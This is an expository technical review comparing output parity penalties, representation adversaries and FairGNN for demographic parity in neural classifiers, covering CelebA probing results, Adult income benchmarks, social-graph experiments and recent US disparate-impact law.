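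The two terms may also target different criteria, for example if a developer combines a parity penalty with an adversary that receives the true label and so enforces class-conditional invariance. Parikh and colleagues prove that this invariance gives equalised odds, so the probabilities s and t from the accuracy example are the true-positive and false-positive rates of both groups. The parity gap is again |π₀ − π₁| |s − t|. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.6, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the gap is 24 percentage points, and the parity penalty can remove it only by making the decisions independent of the label.

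## An output penalty alone: face classifiers that learn gender

A network trained with an output penalty can reach parity in two ways. The encoder can remove the group differences from the representation Z, or it can keep the groups apart in Z so that the head can treat them differently. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Michael Lohaus and colleagues found that the harder they pushed a face classifier towards parity, the easier it usually became to read the protected attribute from its last layer.

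### Reading gender from the last layer

The experiments used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". Lohaus and colleagues picked nine of these labels and tested all 72 ordered pairs, with one label as the target and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at twelve penalty weights from 0 to 30. The penalty was the squared gap between the groups' mean scores. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the 2,048 features in the last layer. They discarded networks whose predictions had become nearly constant.

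In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe's accuracy tended to rise with the penalty weight. Kendall's tau, which measures this tendency, is 1 if a heavier penalty always goes with a more accurate probe and −1 if it always goes with a less accurate one. The rise was statistically significant in 62 pairs, all with a tau above 0.49. A tau of 0.49 means that, for two networks picked at random, the one with the heavier penalty has the more accurate probe about three times in four. The only negative tau was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

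Tau measures how consistent the rise was, not how large. When the target was "attractive" and gender was protected, the penalty raised the probe's accuracy at predicting gender by more than 8 percentage points, from about 90% on the unpenalised network to 98%.

The penalty may lead the network to learn gender because the most accurate classifier under a parity constraint uses a different threshold for each group. A linear head has only one threshold, but it can get the same effect by adding a gender-dependent amount to the score, which requires gender to be a direction in Z. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the probe's accuracy also rose substantially for a few pairs where the unpenalised network was already close to parity, so there was little to correct.

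Lohaus and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, and on a second set of face photographs, FairFace. An absolute-value version of the penalty gave fewer significant results. The pattern also appeared with massaging, which uses no penalty but changes some training labels to bring the groups' base rates together.

But output penalties do not always make the attribute easier to read. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) probed networks trained on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. Three output penalties reduced the parity gap from 19.4 points to between 1.9 and 3.6. The balanced accuracy of a linear probe hardly changed, from 71.7% without a penalty to between 71.0% and 73.7% with one. A probe with two hidden layers stayed at about 79%. On UTKFace, where the networks sorted faces into three age bands and race was the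 protected attribute, a penalty on the predictions lowered the linear probe's accuracy from 69.4% to 64.8%.

These results do not contradict the CelebA finding, because they come from one selected weight per penalty and neither dataset covers gender in faces. They show that a network can come close to parity without making the protected attribute much more readable. The increase in readability may be largest where the input reveals the attribute almost perfectly, as a photograph usually does with gender.

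### Two heads that fold into one

A probe can show that Z contains information about gender, but not that the head uses it. To test whether it does, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that explicitly uses gender and compared its decisions with those of the penalised networks.

Their network has one encoder and two linear heads. Head f predicts the target with the usual cross-entropy loss, and head g predicts the protected attribute with a squared loss. The encoder trains to help both heads, so g has the opposite effect to a representation adversary: it encourages the encoder to keep the attribute in Z. After training, a weighted sum combines the two outputs:

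$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2$$

The network accepts a person if F(x) > 0. Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ = 1.5, and a₂ = −0.5. The network then accepts women with f above 0.5 and men with f above −1. Since f is a log-odds score, these thresholds correspond to predicted probabilities of 62% and 27%. The weighted sum therefore applies a separate threshold to each group, based on the gender that the network infers from the photograph.

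The squared loss matters because the size of the correction depends on g. If g were 4 for one man and 12 for another, a₁g would give the two men very different thresholds. With the squared loss, 94% of g's outputs were within 0.1 of 0 or 1. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain that with a cross-entropy loss, g's raw output would be more likely to overwhelm confident decisions by f. They also extend the construction to more than two groups and to any fairness measure that depends on counts of true and false positives and negatives.

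Because both heads are linear, they can merge into one. Write f(x) = w_f·Z + b_f and g(x) = w_g·Z + b_g. Substituting these into the weighted sum gives

$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g)\cdot Z + (b_f + a_1 b_g + a_2)$$

The merged head is an ordinary linear head with the weight vector w_f + a₁w_g, so the architecture no longer shows that there was a separate gender head. In principle, training a one-headed network with an output penalty could produce the same weights.

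### How closely the two kinds of network agree

To see whether this happens, Lohaus and colleagues took networks trained with a penalty and searched for the a₁ and a₂ that best reproduced each one's decisions. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting points disagree about some people, so the researchers used that disagreement as a baseline. For "attractive" with gender protected, the two-headed network matched a penalised network about as well as a retrained copy of it did. Subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score also recovered the decisions of a network trained with no penalty, again about as well as retraining did. The match was slightly worse in some of the tests with MobileNetV3-Small.

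They then used the reconstruction to measure how much inferred gender affects decisions. For each person, they kept f(x) and replaced g(x) with the median output for the other gender. In the reconstruction of the network closest to parity, this changed up to about 30% of decisions on "attractive", while retraining with a new random seed changed roughly 7%. The correction on this task favours men, so the swap causes some rejected women to be accepted and some accepted men to be rejected.

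The 30% figure applies to the reconstruction and reflects only g's contribution to the score. The swap doesn't change f, which is still affected by hair, make-up and other features that correlate with gender, so the figure doesn't estimate what would happen if the same person had been born a different sex. Removing the gender direction from the penalised network's own representation would test more directly whether its head uses gender. Still, the close match in decisions and the high probe accuracy together make it hard to argue that the gender information is just a by-product.

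The result was much weaker for "smiling", where the penalty reduced the parity gap only from about 15 points to 10 and the swap changed few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues say that in such cases it is hard to tell whether the network treats the groups differently.

### Why the penalty often stopped short of parity

The limited progress on "smiling" was typical. Lohaus and colleagues required each method to cut the unpenalised network's parity gap by at least 50%, and then by at least 80%. The table gives the accuracy of the best ResNet50 model that met each requirement, with gender as the protected attribute.

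| Target | Two heads, gap cut by 50% | Penalty, gap cut by 50% | Two heads, gap cut by 80% | Penalty, gap cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 80.2% | 80.2% | 77.0% | Failed |
| Bags under eyes | 84.2% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| Bangs | 94.6% | Failed | 93.0% | Failed |
| Black hair | 89.1% | 90.2% | 88.8% | Failed |
| Eyeglasses | 97.8% | Failed | 96.5% | Failed |
| High cheekbones | 86.2% | 83.5% | 84.4% | Failed |
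| Smiling | 92.3% | Failed | 91.2% | Failed |
| Young | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.9% | Failed |

The penalty missed the stricter requirement on seven of the eight targets, while the two-headed network always met it. The two-headed network has an advantage because a developer can train it once and then search for the a₁ and a₂ that give the desired gap on validation data. A penalty acts on average scores instead of decisions, and each new weight requires another training run.

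Whether the penalty uses the squared or absolute gap may also matter. The slope of a squared gap is twice the gap, so the push towards parity weakens as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 0.1 the slope is 0.2, whereas the slope of an absolute gap is always 1. When Lohaus and colleagues tried the absolute version on MobileNetV3-Small, it met the 80% requirement on every target, but sometimes made the classifier useless. Accuracy on "smiling" fell to 50%, compared with 91% for the two-headed network.

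More recent penalties have also had limited success with "attractive". In experiments by Shkabrii and colleagues, three output penalties reduced the gap between men and women from 52.8 points to between 20.4 and 25.1. The researchers considered only models that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised network's average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank people), so a looser limit might have allowed smaller gaps.

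### What happens if an adversary removes gender

A representation adversary on the last layer would push the network to erase the information that the penalised head appears to use. If the erasure were complete, adding a₁g(x) to the score could no longer raise one group's scores relative to the other's. The network would have to make the gender-dependent correction in an earlier layer, and accuracy would fall if it did not learn to do so.

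This makes it risky to tune a penalty and then add an adversary without retuning it, because the adversary could undo the correction in the head before the encoder has learned to replace it.

Lohaus and colleagues did not run their analysis on adversarially trained networks. They expected that such networks would not encode gender in the last layer in the same way and would lose more accuracy, because adversarial training aims to make every classifier later trained on the representation fair, not just one.

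An adversary can make the protected attribute harder to predict with a last-layer probe. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a strong adversary reduced a probe's AUC for the protected attribute to 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. But penalising the representation does not guarantee this. Shkabrii and colleagues propose a method that gives the head only some of the features in Z and penalises the statistical dependence between those features and the protected attribute. On "attractive", it reduced the parity gap to 18.3 points, yet a linear probe could still predict gender from those features with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% from the full representation of an unpenalised network.

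No later study seems to have settled whether adversarially trained networks still separate the groups in earlier layers, but *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) offers related evidence. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes revealed the digit, then tested them on digits without stripes. With a linear adversary on the next-to-last layer only, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third reached only 84%. That network had a very wide middle layer that fed into a much narrower one near the output. Adding an adversary on the widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98% as well. Klochkov and colleagues speculate that the narrowing had entangled the stripes with useful features, so that removing the stripes afterwards damaged both.

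The experiment shows that the adversary's position can matter a great deal, but the best position may be different for parity. A face classifier that corrects for gender needs information about gender in its early layers, whereas a digit classifier doesn't need information about the stripes in any layer once the test images lack them.

*Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) compared predictions made from different layers of ordinary ResNets on CelebA and UTKFace. Deeper layers gave more accurate predictions but larger violations of equalised odds. These networks had no parity penalty or adversary, and the comparison measured prediction errors, not how well the group could be predicted from each layer. A direct test would be to train face classifiers with a penalty, with an adversary and with both, and then probe every layer for gender. If gender could no longer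 be predicted from the last few layers but still could from earlier ones, and accuracy held up, that would suggest the correction had moved into the encoder.

### Is this disparate treatment?

Machine learning researchers, including Zafar and colleagues, have often assumed that a model avoids disparate treatment if it does not receive the protected attribute when making decisions. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for many networks trained to satisfy parity. They limit their argument to areas such as employment, education and housing, and note that EU law allows more room to correct indirect discrimination.

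Lohaus and colleagues argue that inferring someone's group can be as unlawful as being told it. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a 1999 Supreme Court case in which the plaintiffs argued that location had served as a proxy for race. The two-headed network infers gender and changes the cut-off to match. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A penalised network makes nearly the same decisions as a two-headed one, and courts accept indirect evidence that an employer systematically treated similar people differently. Lohaus and colleagues therefore conclude that using the penalised network can also be disparate treatment.

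The argument from similar decisions to unlawful treatment depends on who counts as similarly situated. Lohaus and colleagues count two people as similarly situated if f gives them similar scores. But anyone can produce an f by subtracting a multiple of g from a classifier, so f proves nothing unless it measures something relevant to the decision. If f learned from biased labels, an employer could reply that people with similar f scores are not similarly situated, and Lohaus and colleagues accept this as a possible defence in narrow circumstances. They also accept that retraining changes too many decisions for anyone to show that gender decided a particular person's outcome. The evidence therefore has to come from the population as a whole, and it is strongest when the original gap was large and the penalty nearly closed it.

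Legal scholars disagree about when algorithms can lawfully use protected attributes to prevent discrimination. As Lohaus and colleagues recount, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building nondiscrimination into an algorithm's design is safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this advice relies on not knowing how the trained system works, and that a reconstruction supplies that knowledge. Deborah Hellman argued that using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be lawful, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Jason Bent took the strictest view, arguing that using racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only during training. Lohaus and colleagues think this goes too far, since many constraints only check that a model works equally well for every group.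 They think the answer depends on the system and data, and that the law should change to allow fair machine learning explicitly.

An adversary on the representation would not necessarily prevent gender-dependent decisions, because the argument is about the decisions themselves, whichever layer produces them. If the encoder makes the same gender-dependent correction before the last layer, a probe at that layer may find no gender information even though the decisions still match those of a two-headed network.

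### US enforcement since 2022

Federal agencies have since turned away from disparate impact, the part of discrimination law concerned with unequal outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling all agencies to deprioritise its enforcement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. That December, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The law firm Ogletree lists the Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments among those that had followed by June 2026.

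The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted a new enforcement plan on June 4, 2026. The plan prioritizes intentional disparate treatment and names race- and sex-based quotas among its targets, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. A strict parity constraint requires equal acceptance rates, and whether that makes it a quota is untested. The Justice Department has also concluded that the EEOC's earlier disparate-impact guidelines were unlawful. According to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), one concern was that they may pressure employers to consider race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the 80% rule.

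Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims. Crowell's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* notes that employers remain liable unless the statute changes or the Supreme Court overturns *Griggs*, the 1971 decision that established the theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes an opportunity for private plaintiffs to challenge electronic hiring tools as the EEOC withdraws. An employer that drops a parity penalty to avoid a disparate-treatment claim could therefore still face a lawsuit from rejected applicants over the gap the penalty would have reduced.

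## Adversaries compared with output penalties on the Adult income data

Lohaus and colleagues trained their face classifiers without an adversary, but several researchers have compared adversaries with output penalties on the Adult income data. The penalties have mostly done better. However, some of the adversaries took the representation Z as input and others took the prediction, and few of them had much tuning.

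### The dataset

Each Adult record describes one person in the 1994 US Census by features such as age, education, occupation and marital status. Zhao and Gordon used 30,162 records for training and 15,060 for testing. In their version, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label, an income above $50,000 a year. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percentage points.

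The labels are also imbalanced. About three quarters of people have low incomes, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate and has no parity gap. An ordinary network is about 85% accurate, only ten points better, so a fairness method that lowers its accuracy by three points removes nearly a third of that advantage.

The gap between men and women is easy to reproduce. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods later published at ICLR, reports an average gap of 16.7 points over ten runs for a network trained without a fairness method, with a standard deviation of 0.7. *CAFP* (2026) reports gaps of 18.5 to 19.3 points for logistic regression and two tree-based models. Han and colleagues judged several other popular datasets unsuitable for fairness tests because the untreated gap was too small or varied too much. They also found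 that the accuracy reported on Adult differed by as much as 17 points between earlier papers, which had prepared and split the data differently, so it is safer to compare results within one paper than between papers.

### An adversary on the last hidden layer

Zhao and Gordon ran an early controlled test of a representation adversary. Their classifier had three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units. The adversary took the last of these layers, Z, as input and had one hidden layer of 50 units. They varied only the adversary's weight, keeping the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs fixed.

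| Adversary's weight | Accuracy | Sum of the groups' error rates (points) | Difference in error rates (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.3% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 83.8% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.4.

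The sum and difference of the error rates also give the error rate in each group. For men, the error rate rose from 19.5% with no adversary to 23.6% with an adversary weight of 50. For women, it rose from 8.0% to 12.4%. Rejecting every woman regardless of her record would produce an error rate of 11.3%, so the most heavily debiased network was less accurate on women than this rule.

The difference between the groups' error rates hardly changed, although in theory invariance can also reduce it. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise in the data and to differences between the best decision rules for men and women. Their experiment shows that an adversary on Z can work well on Adult, but they did not test an output penalty, so we can't tell whether one would have worked better. They also report no spread across repeated runs.

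### The FFB benchmark and a later rerun

Han and colleagues tested both kinds of method in 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. Their output penalties for parity were the absolute mean gap, the prejudice remover and HSIC. They also tested two adversarial methods: one they call AdvDebias, in which the adversary receives the prediction, and Madras and colleagues' LAFTR, in which it receives Z. LAFTR also trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from Z, which favors a Z that keeps detail.

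HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and parity, particularly on tabular data, but did less well on images. With most methods, a heavier fairness weight reliably reduced the gap. AdvDebias, however, gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off, and changing its weight gave little control over the gap. These results are often cited as evidence that adversarial debiasing is unstable, but AdvDebias applies its adversary to the prediction. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness measurements during training.

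A method can be steady because it changes very little, and a rerun suggests that this may be part of the explanation. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, adapted the FFB code and trained classifiers on Adult and three other datasets. These are the Adult results with sex as the protected attribute:

| Method | Acts on | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Gap in true-positive rates (points) |
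|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | 16 | 9.6 |
| Mean-gap penalty | Prediction | 83% | 0.2 | 33 |
| Prejudice remover | Prediction | 83% | 0.1 | 33 |
| HSIC | Prediction | 83% | 1.8 | 28 |
| LAFTR | Z | 85% | 14 | 1.5 |

LAFTR kept its accuracy but left most of the parity gap in place. With race as the protected attribute, it reduced the gap from 11 points to 10, while the mean-gap penalty reduced it to 5.4.

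Cano Córdoba chose one setting per method by hand and used it on every dataset. In LAFTR, the weights were 2.1 for the adversary, 4 for predicting the label and 8 for reconstructing the input, so the adversary's weight was about 0.5 relative to the prediction loss. Zhao and Gordon's adversary still left a gap of 11.3 points at a weight of 1, so LAFTR may have needed a higher weight. The comparison is rough because the two methods use different loss functions.

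*Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) compares three adversaries that all read Z, including LAFTR, with a method that has no adversary. This method penalises differences between groups in accuracy rather than in positive rates. At its heaviest fairness weight, its parity gap on Adult was 18.6% smaller than the best adversary's. However, the researchers measured the gap on random forests trained afterwards on the frozen representations, which tests what a new head can do with Z and leaves open how the original heads would have compared.

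### The Cauchy–Schwarz comparison

The worst result for an adversary on Adult comes from Liu and colleagues. Their own method is an output penalty based on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which compares the groups' whole score distributions. If p and q are the densities of the two groups' scores, the penalty is

$$D_{CS} = -\log \frac{\left(\int p(r)\,q(r)\,dr\right)^2}{\int p(r)^2\,dr \int q(r)^2\,dr}$$

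This penalty is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table compares it with a direct penalty on the mean gap and with an adversary. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap (points) | Gap in true-positive rates (points) |
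|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63% ± 0.34 | 90.82% | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Direct parity penalty | 82.42% ± 0.39 | 86.91% | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.04% ± 0.51 | 90.84% | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |
| Adversary | 81.58% ± 1.26 | 83.08% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

The adversary lowered accuracy by four points and, on average, left the parity gap unchanged. The gap varied widely between runs, with a mean of 16.3 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Since a gap cannot be negative, a spread this large means that at least one run must have ended with a larger gap than the untreated average.

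It is unclear whether this adversary's input was the encoded representation or the classifier's output. Liu and colleagues describe adversarial debiasing as working on encoded representations, but for this experiment they cite a method by Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer in which the input is the classifier's output. Their batch size, learning rate and number of epochs on Adult also match those in FFB, where AdvDebias uses the classifier's output. The adversary was therefore probably given the output here too. If the two papers used the same implementation, they are not independent evidence that adversaries fail.

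The figures for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also need caution. Liu and colleagues estimate the divergence with a kernel, and they give 10 as an example of the kernel width in their main experiments. But when they tested different widths, the parity gap at 10 was 20.3 points, about ten times the figure in the table, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The direct penalty is better supported, since Cano Córdoba's version of it also nearly closed the gap, at about 83% accuracy.

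### Parity at the expense of true-positive rates

The direct penalty more than doubled the gap in true-positive rates, from 8.4 points to 20.2, and in Cano Córdoba's experiment the gap more than tripled. The gap grew because the base rates are unequal. Suppose a classifier accepts 15% of men and 15% of women. Since 31.0% of men have high incomes, it can accept at most 48% of the high-earning men. Only 11.3% of women have high incomes, so it could accept every high-earning woman.

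Without a penalty, high-earning men are usually more likely than high-earning women to get a positive decision. A strong parity penalty can reverse this. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, derive how far the true-positive rates must shift for such a reversal, and the rates they measured on Adult meet the condition. Their "adversarial" training protects against malicious changes to a model's inputs and does not involve predicting sex. Whether the reversal is a harm depends on how far the labels can be trusted, as does the case for parity itself.

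A classifier can satisfy parity and equalise true-positive rates at once, as the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty nearly did in the main results, but its false-positive rates then differ between groups. If the classifier accepts 15% of each group and 40% of the high earners in each, its false-positive rate has to be 3.8% for men and 11.8% for women. The measure that Liu and colleagues use covers only people with high incomes, so it does not reflect this difference. Rivas and Frank conclude that checking a single fairness metric cannot replace checking all the group rates.

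### What goes wrong in training

The adversary and the encoder push the same loss in opposite directions, so training may never settle. The simplest example has two numbers. One update rule changes x to make the product xy smaller, while another changes y to make it larger. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, and the squared distance from the solution becomes

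$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the pair further away, in a widening spiral. With η = 0.1, the distance grows about twelvefold in 500 steps.

A gradient reversal layer, which Han and colleagues used, also allows both networks to update at once. Real losses are more complicated and can damp the spiral, but similar oscillation can still occur. The encoder removes one trace of sex, the adversary switches to another, and the first trace returns while the encoder works on the second. The final parity gap then depends on when training stops. Han and colleagues got stable fairness measurements by reducing the learning rate in stages and stopping once it was below 0.00001. This stops the networks from changing, but not necessarily at a point near parity.

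A weak adversary causes a different failure. If it learns too slowly or has too few units, its gradient barely changes the encoder, and both accuracy and the parity gap stay close to their values without debiasing. LAFTR showed this pattern in Cano Córdoba's experiment, as did Zhao and Gordon's adversary at a weight of 0.1.

With either kind of fairness term, the network can also collapse to nearly the same decision for everyone. A collapse is easy to recognise on Adult because accuracy is about 75% if the network rejects everyone and about 25% if it accepts everyone. With very narrow kernels, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty produced parity gaps of 3.4 and 4.3 points at an accuracy of 24.8%. The AUC was still about 85%, so the scores ranked people well, although Liu and colleagues call the result a nearly random classifier. Almost all the scores were above the threshold, so a higher threshold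 might have made the model usable.

Oscillation during training best fits the results from the adversary that Liu and colleagues tested. A weak adversary would not have lowered accuracy by four points, and a collapse would have closed the gap. But the averages could also combine runs that failed in different ways, and only the training curves of the individual runs could show which explanation is right.

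### Whether tuning could explain the ranking

Part of the difference probably comes from tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten weights for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5, and fifteen for their own penalty, spanning eight orders of magnitude. Zhao and Gordon got their best result at a weight of 5, above the adversary's range in Liu and colleagues' search, although the same weight may have a different effect in another network. An adversary also has its own size, learning rate and number of steps per encoder step, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report searching over these.

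Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues searched a similarly narrow range for the direct penalty, from 0.5 to 4, and the penalty still worked consistently across runs. In FFB, AdvDebias was erratic across its whole range of weights. A developer could train several adversarial models and keep the one that does best on validation data, but this multiplies the compute needed for training and uses up data. The output penalty is easier to tune, which is a practical advantage even if a well-tuned adversary can match its results.

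The evidence is weakest for adversaries on Z. Zhao and Gordon's adversary worked, LAFTR had little effect at one hand-picked setting, and the erratic results come from adversaries that take, or probably take, the prediction as input. A fair comparison would use the same encoder and tuning budget for the mean-gap penalty, an adversary on the prediction and an adversary on Z, and would report every run.

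*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) has the closest design from that year. It gave every method a comparable tuning budget on 21 datasets, with 11 random seeds each. Two methods that nest one optimisation problem inside another won most often, especially under the strictest parity limit, though results varied between seeds. The models in this benchmark predict continuous quantities, so the results are not evidence for or against the ranking on Adult.

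## Both constraints together: FairGNN on social networks

On the Adult dataset, researchers mostly tested adversaries and output penalties against each other. FairGNN, which Dai and Wang published in 2021, combines both in one loss. It also includes a third neural network that predicts users' protected attribute, because a developer may know it for only a few hundred users on a social network.

### Why links between similar people widen the gap

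A graph neural network classifies people using their own features and those of the people they are linked to. Each layer combines a person's representation with a summary, often an average, of their neighbours' representations. After two layers, Z also reflects friends of friends. Dai and Wang used two common types: the graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages neighbours with fixed weights, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each link.

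Averaging a feature over neighbours reduces noise, which makes the groups easier to tell apart if neighbours mostly belong to the same group. Suppose a feature averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with a variance of 1 in each. A rule that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1, a gap of 38 points. If we replace each person's value with the average over that person and eight friends from the same group, with all nine values independent, the group means stay at 0 and 1 but the standard deviation falls to a third. The same rule then accepts 7% of group 0 and 93% of group 1. If four of the eight friends came from the other group, the gap would be only 13 points.

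Real friendships are closer to the first case. Dai and Wang's main dataset, Pokec-z, has 882,765 links between users from two regions, and only 4.5% of them cross from one region to the other. With these group sizes, random links would cross about 46% of the time. An ordinary neural network that ignored the links was 65.3% accurate, with a parity gap of 3.8 points between the regions. A GCN raised accuracy to 70.2% and the gap to 9.9 points.

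### The networks and the loss

Pokec is a Slovak social network, and the data date from 2012. Pokec-z covers 67,797 users in one province, and Pokec-n covers 66,569 in another. The model predicts a user's field of work, and region is the protected attribute. Training uses the field of work of 500 users and the region of 200.

FairGNN's encoder is a GCN or GAT, and its head is linear. A separate GCN, the estimator, learns from the 200 known cases to predict everyone else's region. Write Ã for a user's known region or, where that is missing, the estimate. The adversary tries to predict Ã from Z, the representation in the last layer. The output penalty is the absolute covariance between Ã and the score R. Dai and Wang added it because adversarial training is unstable and can leave a discriminatory classifier if it fails to converge. The full loss is

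$$\min_{\theta_E, \theta_H, \theta_S} \max_{\varphi} \; L_{task} + L_{est} + \alpha \lvert \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde A, R) \rvert - \beta L_{adv}$$

where θ_S are the estimator's parameters and L_est is its cross-entropy on the users whose region is known. Dai and Wang define the adversary's objective as a log-likelihood, which the adversary should raise, and then subtract it. The minus sign is correct only if L_adv is a cross-entropy, as it is here.

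Training runs as follows:

1. The estimator trains alone on the users whose region is known.
2. It estimates the region of all the other users.
3. A gradient step updates the encoder, head, adversary and estimator using the full loss.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training converges.

For stability, the adversary learns from the estimated probabilities. If the estimator gives a user an 80% chance of being in group 1, the adversary's target is 0.8.

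### Results on Pokec and NBA players

Dai and Wang also tested FairGNN on 403 NBA players, with links from Twitter. The model predicted whether a player's salary was above the median, and the protected attribute was nationality (US or overseas). The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the gaps.

| Data and network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FairGNN | Parity gap, plain (points) | Parity gap, FairGNN (points) |
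|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, GCN | 70.2% | 70.0% | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Pokec-z, GAT | 70.4% | 70.1% | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 70.5% | 70.1% | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
| Pokec-n, GAT | 70.3% | 70.0% | 9.4 ± 0.7 | 0.6 ± 0.3 |
| NBA, GCN | 71.2% | 71.1% | 7.9 ± 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| NBA, GAT | 71.9% | 71.5% | 10.2 ± 2.5 | 0.7 ± 0.5 |

FairGNN removed at least 87% of the gap in every row and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. It also shrank the gap in true-positive rates, from 9.1 points to 1.7 for the GCN on Pokec-z, whereas strong parity penalties on Adult had widened that gap.

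Parity reduces accuracy much less on Pokec than on Adult because the groups' base rates are closer. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives label counts for four versions of the Pokec graphs, in which the base rates differ by 1.5 to 6.6 points, compared with almost 20 on Adult. A classifier that is wrong about 30% of the time can reach parity while staying far above the lower bound on its errors. These results therefore provide little evidence of how much accuracy FairGNN would lose where base rates differ widely.

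FairGNN's advantage in accuracy comes mostly from the graph. The earlier fairness methods in Dai and Wang's comparison were less accurate on Pokec-z, between 65.2% and 68.0%, but none of them used a graph neural network as the classifier. An adversary on the score, for example, achieved 65.2% accuracy with a gap of 1.9 points. The ordinary network without links was 65.3% accurate, so the adversary halved the gap while losing only 0.1 points of accuracy.

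### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and Wang prove that an adversary trained on estimated regions can still produce parity between the true regions. The main assumption is that, within each true group, the estimator's errors are unrelated to Z. A little algebra then gives

$$P(Z \mid \tilde A = 1) - P(Z \mid \tilde A = 0) = c\,\left[P(Z \mid A = 1) - P(Z \mid A = 0)\right]$$

where c = P(A = 1 | Ã = 1) − P(A = 1 | Ã = 0), which is 1 for a perfect estimator and 0 for a useless one. If the estimated groups have identical distributions of Z and c is not zero, the true groups do too, and parity follows. When training removes only part of the difference, however, the quality of the estimator matters. With c = 0.5, the difference between the true groups is twice as large as the one the adversary can detect.

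Noise has a similar effect on the output penalty. Under the same assumption, if r₀ and r₁ are the average values of Ã in the two true groups, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde A, R) = (r_1 - r_0)\, p(1 - p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so errors weaken the penalty without changing what it aims for, and a larger α can compensate. Dai and Wang's theorem about the penalty says that if the scores are independent of the group, the covariance is zero. Parity would need the reverse, which is false, because equal mean scores don't guarantee equal positive rates.

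The assumption about errors is also doubtful. Dai and Wang defend it by pointing out that the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks use the same features and links. If a user's friends mostly live in the other region, the estimator may assign the user to the wrong region, and the user may also get a Z typical of that region.

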